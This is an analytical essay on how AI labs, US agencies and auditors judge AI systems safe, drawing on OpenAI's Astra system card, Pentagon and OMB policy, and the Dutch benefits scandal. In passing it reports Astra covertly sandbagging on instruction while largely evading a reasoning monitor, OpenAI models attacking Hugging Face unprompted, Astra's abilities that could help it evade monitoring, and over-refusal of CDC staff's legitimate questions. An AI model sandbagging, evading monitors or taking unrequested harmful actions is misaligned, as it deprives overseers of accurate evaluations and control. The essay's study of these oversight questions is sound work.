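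The evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows the habits of a research profession. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI distrusted the score because Astra might have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one it recalled. OpenAI then built a second version of the test using only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found two previously unknown flaws.

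In another test, experts asked Astra to break into real software without giving it any ideas or direction. It produced a working attack on a browser after 29 hours. The experts noticed that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they had Astra try again on that version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

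The outside evidence was less alarming. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's own detailed results covered two hardened targets, while its definition refers to "many". The evidence did not settle the rating, and OpenAI chose the more serious one.

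The thresholds for biological weapons are mostly based on how well human experts do. Astra refuses some questions that it could answer, so OpenAI reports each score both unadjusted and with those refusals counted as correct.

| Test of practical laboratory knowledge | Threshold | Astra's score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
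| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in experts' own protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds after adjustment, and OpenAI treated it as High. On the tacit knowledge test, the result depended entirely on how the evaluators treated refusals. The thresholds for Critical are less settled. OpenAI drew on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts to set them for three new tests, and it acknowledges that this was difficult. Astra did not reach the Critical threshold on any of the three, or on a fourth, older test.

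The gap between a threshold and its tests is widest for AI self-improvement. A model counts as High if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. This definition describes a change in how a company works, but the tests use separate tasks, such as finding 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78 percent, which was below the threshold for High. A survey of how much faster the researchers now work would measure that change more directly.

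All of these tests depend on the model trying to do well. When OpenAI instructed Astra to fail questions about dangerous knowledge and hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect a model that covertly failed tests on purpose. Astra was following instructions, though, and OpenAI's other evaluations found it better behaved than Sol. Still, deciding that a model is below a threshold now depends partly on trusting the model, so one half of the release rule relies on the other half.

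### Sufficient safeguards

Because Astra had reached the Critical level, OpenAI had to show that its safeguards were sufficient. It considered two ways Astra could cause a cyber disaster: a malicious person might use it, or the model might take harmful actions that nobody had asked for. Other OpenAI models had already taken such actions in July, when they attacked Hugging Face.

To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests. Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 percent for Sol. Other systems scan conversations and block dangerous answers that Astra still gives. For the second danger, OpenAI relies mainly on alignment training, backed by a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. OpenAI warns that the monitor may miss bad behavior or intervene too late. For some requests from outside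 software, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot pause the conversation.

Whether a lab judges a model's safeguards sufficient also depends on who will use it. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to build a demonstration attack. With Daybreak Blue, a program for approved security workers, it completed 92 percent, because defenders need such demonstrations to judge how serious a flaw is. Anthropic takes the same approach with two separately named products. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for Mythos.

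### Who decides, and when

At OpenAI, evaluators write a report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides and accepts any risk that remains after the safeguards. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

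This part of the process follows the corporate logic. Top management appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". For Astra, the group made its recommendation and OpenAI's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI publishes a summary of the safeguards report but keeps the full version internal, partly because the details could help attackers.

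The Critical rating tested OpenAI's policy, whose 2025 text calls for the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On August 7, OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned training run, while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28.

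A defender of OpenAI could say that Astra had not yet received a definite Critical rating in early August, and that the new requirements were the standard the policy called for. A critic could reply that "halt" means stopping everything until the standard exists. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it on August 18, 2026, so OpenAI was working partly from unfinished rules when the policy mattered most.

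The slowdown nevertheless left some research on hold because it did not meet the new requirements, and OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. A policy meant only to satisfy outsiders would not have interfered with training in this way.

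The market's influence is easiest to see in the timing. OpenAI said it revised its framework in 2025 partly because it was releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. The framework also says OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to confirm this rigorously, announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and conclude that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. Even with these serious conditions, the clause lets a competitor's behavior affect what counts as safe enough.

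OpenAI released Astra to the public 27 days after the first warning. By then, the UK's AI Security Institute had found that the model had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but the institute had limited time and could not finish testing Astra as an agent. Unfinished tests are what one would expect if commercial pressure set the release date, but they could also reflect the institute's own capacity. OpenAI has not published how it chose the date.

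Governments have some influence too. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay, according to an official quoted by Axios. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices align with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. Companies thus now answer to governments partly through rules they wrote for themselves.

### What the rule leaves out

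No threshold in the Preparedness Framework covers the harm a model could do by summarizing benefits applications badly, for example by omitting facts that would help an applicant. OpenAI does test for many everyday harms, and the system card includes results on self-harm, teenage users, false statements and medical questions. But the framework does not tie these tests to a threshold that could stop a release. On September 22, nearly three weeks after the launch, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical tests, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation. A similar error in the cyber results could have changed the model's rating and the safeguards it required.

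The lab also has limited control over how people use the model. OpenAI's usage policy contractually prohibits malicious activity, and the company can ban accounts, but it cannot see whether a caseworker checks a summary before denying a claim. Its technical safeguards also depend partly on customers. Companies that build products on Astra can attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one person instead of the whole company. Business customers can arrange to receive alerts about possible misalignment, which their own security teams then have to investigate.

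The framework requires a new assessment when deployment conditions change significantly. Its examples are changes OpenAI itself would make, such as releasing the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) or adding major features. But if an agency moves Astra from drafting letters to ranking applicants, OpenAI might have no reason to notice.

### Safety and ethics staff

Two older studies suggest how such limits affect the people who raise concerns inside technology companies. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed "ethics owners", their term for employees responsible for ethics at Silicon Valley firms. They found that three beliefs common in the industry shaped this work: that the most able people should make the decisions, that technology can solve social problems, and that the market limits what a company can do. Ethics owners had to challenge these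 beliefs while using them to justify their work.

Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. The workers described decoupling, where a company adopts a formal policy while daily work continues unchanged. Product launches took priority over ethical concerns. Companies rewarded progress on metrics, and ethics was hard to measure. Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships the work depended on. People who raised problems took personal risks, which were greater for those from marginalized groups.

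Both studies came out before the first frontier safety policies and rely on what staff told interviewers, so they cannot show how release decisions work now. They do help explain what the policies changed. An OpenAI evaluator who worries about cyberattacks now has numerical tests, a threshold and a formal place in the launch process, all of which Ali's interviewees lacked. OpenAI also lets any employee report a suspected violation of the framework or ask for a summary of the test results. A colleague who worries about unfair decisions about benefits has fewer of these advantages, because the framework does not list that harm. The policies may therefore have reduced decoupling for the listed dangers but changed it little for others.

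### The dispute over thresholds

Labs defend thresholds as a way to direct attention to the worst outcomes and plan for them. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the gravest risks get proportionate attention. Astra supports part of this argument. OpenAI had defined the Critical level more than a year earlier, so a test result in August led to action within a day, without anyone first having to argue about whether such a capability was dangerous.

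Critics doubt that the rule commits a lab to much. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, praises the framework's clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objects that the sections on safeguards do not state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. This seems the most important weakness, because "sufficiently minimize" could mean a one in a hundred chance of disaster or one in a million, and OpenAI could honestly apply either standard.

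Labs can also change the thresholds. By August 2026 Anthropic had changed two of its thresholds since its previous risk report, those for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Revision is reasonable when the science is young, and Anthropic published the changes, but the company that revises a threshold also profits from the models that have to meet it. Outsiders have also challenged how Anthropic applies its policy. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card for Anthropic's November models, accuses the company of gaslighting readers about one of its threat models for autonomous AI.

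What OpenAI did with Astra is hard to predict from self-interest. The Critical rating brought delays, extra computing costs and public scrutiny, and Irregular's results would have helped the company justify a lower one. But the rating also signalled to customers that Astra was exceptionally capable, and underrating it could have been disastrous after the Hugging Face incident. A better test would be a model that OpenAI rated Critical and then kept off the market while a competitor sold something similar.

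### The labs' answers to the three questions

The risks labs consider are mainly capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe and that someone could measure before release. This is a researcher's idea of risk, narrowed by the company's choice of which harms to list. It directs attention to what the model can do and away from the workplace where people will use it.

Success means that a lab can release the model and defend the decision with evidence. OpenAI counted it as a success that Astra refused more dangerous requests and fewer harmless ones than Sol. Professional and market standards agree here, since an overcautious model is both poor engineering and a poor product. They conflict when gathering better evidence would take more time, and then top management decides.

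Under OpenAI's policy, the chief executive or a delegate accepts the residual risk of releasing a model. This covers only severe harm in the tracked categories. The policy does not name anyone at the lab who accepts the risk that a benefits office will rely on a bad summary.

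## How government agencies decide that an AI system is safe to use

A frontier lab leaves some risks for its customers to manage. When the customer is a public agency, officials have to decide whether the law allows the use, whether the system works, whether an outsider could break into it, and whom it might harm. Agencies usually give these questions to different offices, and each office uses its own evidence and definition of "safe".

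### The steps of an approval

An agency first checks its legal authority, because a public body needs a legal basis for its actions, whereas a company may generally do whatever the law does not forbid. The agency's lawyers ask whether a statute covers the task and what privacy law lets it do with people's data.

Security authorization comes next. For a cloud service, FedRAMP examines how the provider controls access, encrypts data, fixes known flaws and responds to break-ins, among other things. The required level (Low, Moderate or High) depends on how much damage a leak, a corrupted file or an outage would do. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, adds its own Impact Levels. Level 2 is for public and other low-risk information, Levels 4 and 5 are for controlled unclassified information, and Level 6 is for information classified up to Secret.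 An official at the agency then accepts the remaining security risk by signing an "authority to operate".

In June 2025, GSA and the Department of War authorized Anthropic's model Claude for FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Like OpenAI's FedRAMP approval, this authorization concerned data protection, not whether Claude would summarize a file correctly or treat two applicants alike.

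In an impact assessment, officials describe the system's purpose, the quality of its data and the people it could harm. US civil agencies have to do this only for uses they classify as "high-impact".

Testing shows how the system behaves on the agency's own work. Before the Department of War approves a new Claude model, the department and outside cloud providers give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, and it cannot see the department's prompts once the model is in use. The department therefore knows more than Anthropic about how Claude performs in military work, but less about how Anthropic trained the model.

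Finally, an accountable official approves the use. In practice there may be several, because an official who can accept the risk of a security breach may have no authority over privacy or the quality of decisions. Guidance can also be limited to one concern. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains when the output of an AI system becomes a federal record, and states that it sets no policy on privacy, security or ethical use.

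### Four meanings of "safe"

The offices involved are usually judging one of four things.

| Meaning of "safe" | Who usually judges it | Typical evidence | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful | Lawyers and privacy officers | Statutes, privacy reviews | The agency uses data it had no right to use |
| Secure from adversaries | Information security staff | Audits, attempted break-ins | A foreign government steals case files |
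| Reliable for the mission | Program managers and testers | Trials on real tasks | The model refuses an urgent question |
| Fair to citizens | Civil rights staff and chief AI officers | Impact assessments, error rates, appeals | The model wrongly flags one group more often than others |

A system can pass three of these and fail the fourth. The offices get their standards of evidence from their professions and their authority from the state.

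A safeguard that a lab considers successful can also look like a failure to an agency. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts from CDC staff. Labs train models to refuse requests for help with dangerous pathogens, and an agency that studies disease outbreaks plausibly sends many prompts that resemble those requests. The refusals would not have shown up in a security review, because refusing to answer is not a security flaw.

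The CDC had been using a product that wasn't set up for its work, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model suitable. Government lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly in court, but the judge found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC considered the model's limits malicious or even negligent, or that it disliked the solution. The case is weak evidence of a deep conflict between institutional logics, because both sides seem to have agreed about what the CDC should be able to do.

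### The Department of War's strategy

The Department of War (2026) ranked one meaning of "safe" above the others in the AI strategy that Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on January 9. The department set out to become an "AI-first" force, and Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

A serious argument for this ranking is that soldiers may die if their side is slow and an adversary gains an advantage from AI, and no test of a model would reveal that risk. But Hegseth did not define "imperfect alignment". It could mean that a model refuses a lawful order or that it takes a destructive action nobody asked for. The strategy also covers both office work and "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. An alignment failure that wastes an hour in an office could kill the wrong people during a strike, so a single ranking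 for both seems hard to justify.

Hegseth backed the ranking with incentives. He wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. Project leaders must report how fast they deploy AI, and the department will base future funding mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects the mission. An official who delays a model for another month of testing will look worse on at least one of these measures.

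Hegseth also ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that are not set by statute. He listed testing, certification and authorities to operate among the areas where "blockers" needed removing. The board cannot waive checks that Congress has written into law. For example, the defense act for fiscal 2026 requires a policy on AI cybersecurity and a team to set standards for testing and performance (Courtney, 2026, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*).

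Courtney, a Navy officer, also found that security authorizations routinely take three to six months or longer, which makes the 30-day goal unrealistic without a new process. Some of the delay comes from duplication. If the Air Force certified a model that predicts when aircraft engines need maintenance, and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy's testers would not even have to read the Air Force's evidence. The department could save time here by agreeing on common standards, without accepting more risk. The board would deal with such problems one at a time, after they had caused a delay.

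The strategy's "any lawful use" clause affects who sets the limits on how the department uses AI. Hegseth gave officials 180 days to add it to every contract for AI services, and said the department must use models without usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications". Under such a contract, a lab could not forbid a lawful use, and the government's lawyers would normally be the first to decide what is lawful. The law firm Holland & Knight warned contractors in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* that the clause could conflict with common safety guardrails as well as usage policies. Anthropic refused to accept the clause for two kinds of use, which led to the litigation in which the CDC incident came up.

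President Trump extended the approach in June 2026 with NSPM-11, a memorandum for all national security agencies. It calls for systems that are robust, steerable and controllable, with clear lines of accountability, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). These qualities are close to what AI researchers mean by alignment, so the administration has not dismissed alignment, but it wants the government to decide how the systems are steered. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) explains that the memorandum also tells agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy.

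### Speed and procedure in a British defense program

British research gives some support to Hegseth's complaint about procedure. *Institutional challenges in agile adoption* (Baxter, Dacre and colleagues, 2023) uses institutional logics to study Programme Cortisone, which builds medical IT systems for the British armed forces. The program began in 2006 with a plan fixed in advance. Nearly ten years later, it had overspent and reached almost none of its milestones. In 2015 the Ministry of Defence approved a new version based on "agile" methods, in which small teams deliver software in short cycles and revise the requirements as they learn. At the time of the study in 2021, the program had met nine of its ten latest goals and was a few weeks late on the tenth.

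The researchers interviewed 17 people from the military, the civil service and contractors. They found that central government was promoting agile methods, although earlier work had led them to expect resistance from the state. The resistance came instead from the ministry's hierarchy and rules, which the researchers classed under the corporate logic. One interviewee described making the same business case sound traditional to the ministry and agile to the Cabinet Office.

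Another interviewee explained that the ministry largely fixes a project's performance, time and cost targets when it approves the project. The interviewee said that about three-quarters of projects then miss these targets, and that this was "not an issue". Baxter and colleagues call this an accountability paradox. Officials follow the rules to show that they are careful with public money, even though projects run under those rules usually fail. Following the rules can therefore protect officials from blame without making the project safer.

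But removing checks, the approach a waiver board suggests, was only part of why the program succeeded. The ministry also took over the design of the system and the risk from its suppliers. It paid the suppliers for their time, directed their work and could end a contract without penalty. Accepting this responsibility helped the ministry move faster.

The study is less convincing as a test of the theory. Baxter and colleagues coded the interviews with four ideal types they had chosen beforehand, then revised the types where they did not fit the ministry. For the corporate logic, they replaced market position with public mandate as the source of legitimacy and described the department as a bureaucracy. The revised logic looks very much like the state logic in Thornton's table, so the clash they found between state and corporation could equally be a dispute between two parts of the state. The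 program was also not an AI project, and its approvals concerned money and delivery more than harm.

### The rules for civil agencies

American civil agencies work under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces this memorandum and its Biden-era predecessor to the same decade of advocacy that produced the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The two administrations had very different politics, but both kept the basic idea that agencies must manage certain risks before they use AI.

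The Biden administration had separate categories for AI systems that affect rights and those that affect safety. M-25-21 merges them into "high-impact" AI, which JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* describes as systems whose outputs materially affect rights, services, safety or sensitive federal resources. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and have people oversee them. An agency that cannot properly reduce the risks must stop using the system.

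M-25-21 was still in force in August 2026, but OMB and GSA have added to it. GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* reports that a second OMB memorandum tells agencies to get documents from vendors about how they trained a model, how they reduced its risks and how it scored on tests of accuracy and bias. Since October 19, 2026, a GSA contract clause has also required contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and has let the government check models for "unsolicited ideological content". *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that this could mean very different things to different people.

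The strictest rules apply only to AI uses classified as high-impact. M-25-21 presumes that some uses, including decisions about hiring and about applications for federal services, are high-impact if the AI output is "a principal basis" for the agency's action. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants usually falls outside the category. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) quotes OPM's reasoning that if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, the official's own review justifies the decision.

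OPM wanted to help agencies that it considered too cautious, and its argument is sound if the independent review actually happens. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, replied that a tool which summarizes and recommends candidates can strongly influence who gets a job without making the decision. In October 2026, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said staff cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If nobody has time for an independent review, OPM's reason for exempting the tool no longer holds.

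The Department of Homeland Security's directive of September 2026 bans improper large-scale surveillance with AI, but it lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including that ban, if the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. According to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026), Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the officer can do this without independent review from the privacy or civil rights offices and without telling Congress or the public. This power is more worrying because the officer who decides when the ban applies is also expected to promote AI. A fact sheet on M-25-21, quoted by the government technology outlet MeriTalk, redefines chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates".

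### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how much harm an agency can do when it judges a risk model mainly by its usefulness against fraud. From 2013, the tax authority used a model trained on past benefit applications to give new ones a risk score, and staff checked those with the highest scores. For part of this period, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that these staff received no explanation of why the model had given a family a high score.

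When the authority checked a claim, it often stopped payments and demanded documents. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could lead it to reclaim a whole year's benefits. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, many with low incomes or a migrant background. Some owed tens of thousands of euros, and families lost homes and jobs.

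Officials had reasons to think that they were succeeding. In 2013, politicians demanded tougher action after learning that Bulgarian gangs had been collecting Dutch benefits. Amnesty also found that the authority had to recover enough money through its anti-fraud work to cover the cost of that work. Money reclaimed from parents who had made mistakes counted towards this goal in the same way as money reclaimed from criminals.

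In 2017 the National Ombudsman found that the tax authority had treated 232 families too harshly during an investigation of one childcare agency. An advisory committee led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner concluded in 2019 that "institutional bias" had affected the same investigation. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in July 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality data, including in the model, was unlawful and discriminatory. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, found violations of basic principles of the rule of law and blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month.

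The model was only one cause of the harm. The 232 families came under suspicion because of the childcare agency they used, and the harsh repayments came from the law and how officials and judges interpreted it. The model helped decide who would face that treatment, partly based on nationality. Testing only the model's accuracy could have missed the worst danger, which was what happened to a family after the model flagged it.

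The state logic can justify both the crackdown and the criticism of it, because officials are supposed to protect public money and also treat citizens fairly. The Danish police similarly found support in a single logic for opposite policies. Self-interest explains part of the case more simply, since a team that has to pay for itself will look for money to recover. But it does not explain why judges, who had no recovery target, accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years.

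The case is also a difficult one for OPM's reasoning. A Dutch official checked the flagged applications, so an agency could have argued that the score was not the principal basis for any decision. That argument would fail a strict reading of OPM's test, because staff who did not know why the model had flagged a family could not evaluate its logic, but an agency under pressure to save time might read the test more loosely.

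### The case for leaving the judgment to officials

Supporters of the "any lawful use" clause argue on democratic grounds that a usage policy lets a private firm restrict what an elected government may do. Voters can remove a government, legislatures can change the law and courts can overrule an agency, but the public cannot vote out the head of an AI company. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over his department. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted part of this argument. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts his public statement that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The argument also applies to civil agencies, because the CDC has a better claim than a software company to decide which questions about disease its scientists should ask.

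The law may be out of date. Amodei argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use can be lawful only because no legislature has considered it. Secret waivers and classified programs also keep the public from knowing what officials are doing and holding them responsible. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a statement from a privacy group, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights in NSPM-11.

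The Dutch case is probably the best evidence of these limits. Ministers, members of parliament and judges all had legitimate authority, yet the harm continued for years. Democratic institutions eventually exposed it and brought down a government, which no usage policy could have done, but by then many families were ruined.

A mandate also gives an official the right to accept a risk, but no information about how large it is. Anthropic told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and an election cannot settle whether that is true. Officials could test the claim themselves, but that would take time, which the January strategy treats as the scarcer resource.

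### How government deployers answer the three questions

Agencies count breaking the law, losing data, failing at the mission and harming citizens as risks, but the weight they give to each depends on the setting. The January strategy treats delay as a danger in itself and gives it more weight than alignment. M-25-21 puts more weight on rights and services, at least for uses that an agency classifies as high-impact. Elections can also change these priorities. For example, Homeland Security's 2026 directive removed or edited language about equity and underserved communities.

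For most agencies, success means carrying out a lawful task under proper authority, but in practice they often measure something narrower, such as the speed of deployment or the money recovered from fraud. The demand for services affects officials' views of AI even before they adopt a system. Madan and Ashok (2024), in *Making Sense of AI Benefits*, surveyed 272 people in Canadian public administration and interviewed 38. Of the institutional pressures they tested, only the pressure to deliver services significantly affected how beneficial people thought AI would be.

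Officials with a public mandate divide responsibility by office for how an agency uses an AI system. When a tool summarizes benefits applications for caseworkers, whether anyone accepts the risk of a bad summary depends on how the agency classifies the tool. OMB memorandum M-25-21 requires an impact assessment and human oversight if the agency decides that the summary is a principal basis for granting or denying benefits. If the agency decides instead that the basis is the caseworker's own judgment, the rules require neither, and there may be no official who has formally accepted the risk that the caseworker will trust a bad summary.

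## How third-party auditors decide what they can vouch for

An agency that buys an AI model can't see how the lab trained it, and the lab has a financial interest in calling it safe. Third-party auditors can supply evidence that comes from neither side. But people tend to call several kinds of work auditing, so an official needs to know what the auditors did before relying on their assessment.

### Testing, checking and certifying

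*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures the properties of an AI system or of the organization running it, from verification, which establishes whether a particular claim is true. The paper defines an audit as including both and requires the auditor to see non-public information. Companies can also pay to have their management system certified. This system consists of the policies, roles and records they use to control their work.

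| | Testing a model | Checking a developer's claims | Certifying a management system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The lab, a government or donors | The lab or the auditor's other funders | The company that wants the certificate |
| Who sets the scope | The evaluator, within the access the lab allows | The lab and the auditor, by contract | The company, which chooses what the certificate covers |
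| What access the auditor gets | Usually the model alone, as a customer would use it | Internal documents, test results and sometimes staff | Procedures, records and staff |
| What outsiders may read | Whatever the agreement with the lab permits | Often a summary or a redacted report | The certificate and its scope, rarely the full findings |
| What a good result means | The model did not do something dangerous under stated conditions | The evidence supports the claim | The company follows a recognized set of procedures |

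Most outside work on frontier models is testing, in which evaluators send the model prompts and study its answers. Only a few evaluators have seen more, such as the model's written reasoning. The results describe one version of a system, and companies frequently update the system without letting evaluators examine it again.

Auditors who check claims start from the lab's own argument, as METR did with Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by an industry body whose members develop frontier models, describes several ways to do this. An auditor can repeat the lab's tests, ask whether they measure what the lab thinks they measure, or follow the reasoning from the results to the decision to release. For example, a hacking exercise may test a model's skill at puzzles more than its ability to attack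 a real system. Repeating a test can also expose mistakes in how the lab ran it. An outsider who had repeated OpenAI's medical tests of Astra might have caught the error that the company corrected only after launch.

The main international standard for certifying AI management is ISO/IEC 42001, which dates from 2023. The certifier checks, among other things, that the company has made people responsible for AI risks and assesses those risks regularly. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a follow-up audit each year. A procurement officer can check a certificate in minutes but learns almost nothing about the model from it. The standard sets no limit on what a model may do, so a certified company could still sell one that gives dangerous medical advice.

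### Four levels of assurance

An auditor can be right about the system they examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. A lab might offer its best-behaved model for audit while its staff use a riskier one internally. Someone might loosen a filter or connect a new tool after the audit, which changes what the model can do. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm when software lets it chain many actions together. Anyone who steals a model can run it without the safeguards the auditor tested.

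The proposed AI Assurance Levels indicate how many of these errors an auditor has ruled out.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could say | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks; several versions of the model, a few internal documents | In the time available, we found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; documents that don't match practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
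| 2, moderate | Months; safety cases, training samples, interviews across the company | We reproduced the lab's own tests, and it followed its release procedure for this model | Problems outside the sample; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; every model, and authority to examine anything | The lab has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that involves collusion or compromised monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
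| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several teams | The lab kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor trusts the company. At level 1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At level 2, they rely mostly on evidence they gathered themselves, but assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is deceiving them. Level 4 draws on arms control, where inspectors have to plan for a government that wants to cheat.

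Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. When they published in January 2026, only level 1 was practical. They thought level 2 might be ready by mid-2026 and the higher levels during 2027, but only with enough investment. They call their cost estimates highly uncertain.

A level 1 conclusion is easy to misread. An auditor who finds no evidence of a dangerous ability after three weeks has not ruled it out, but a busy buyer may well remember it as ruled out. The levels also measure confidence, not safety. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a lab's safeguards are terrible, so a lab that advertised its level as a safety grade would be misusing it.

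Several of the coauthors work for organizations that assess AI systems or test products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. These organizations would probably gain work if customers and governments demanded more audits. This interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but the coauthors' view of how much auditing is needed deserves the same scrutiny as a lab's view of its own safety.

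The proposal also covers only developers, not organizations that deploy a model someone else built, although Brundage and colleagues think high-risk settings need their own assessments. Auditors could therefore confirm at the highest level that OpenAI had kept every promise it made about Astra without looking at how a benefits office uses it.

### How the labs see outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a lab's internal processes. Brundage and colleagues agree almost word for word, and their main disagreement with the Forum is over who controls the assessment. The Forum would have developers bring in outsiders at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen an inquiry when they find a problem. They also consider the whole company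 the most important thing to audit, while the Forum sets broader auditing aside and focuses on particular models and safeguards.

The labs have a reasonable case, because their own staff know the models far better than any outside auditor, and few outside organizations can do this work both rigorously and securely. Auditors may be unable to repeat a test exactly because a model's answers vary or because the lab would have to reveal trade secrets. The Frontier Model Forum also accepts that outsiders should sometimes use their own methods to check a lab's conclusion.

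These points support giving a lab some say over timing and security. They are weaker reasons to let it decide how deeply the auditor investigates, because a lab that expected bad news in one area could easily use its greater knowledge to direct the auditor to another.

The Forum's definition of third-party assessment also covers outsiders who supply expertise or staff that the lab lacks. Someone in that role is closer to a contractor than to an auditor. Yet a system card may list both kinds of work as outside testing. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often omit the method and sometimes the evaluator's name.

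### Independence and the people who pay

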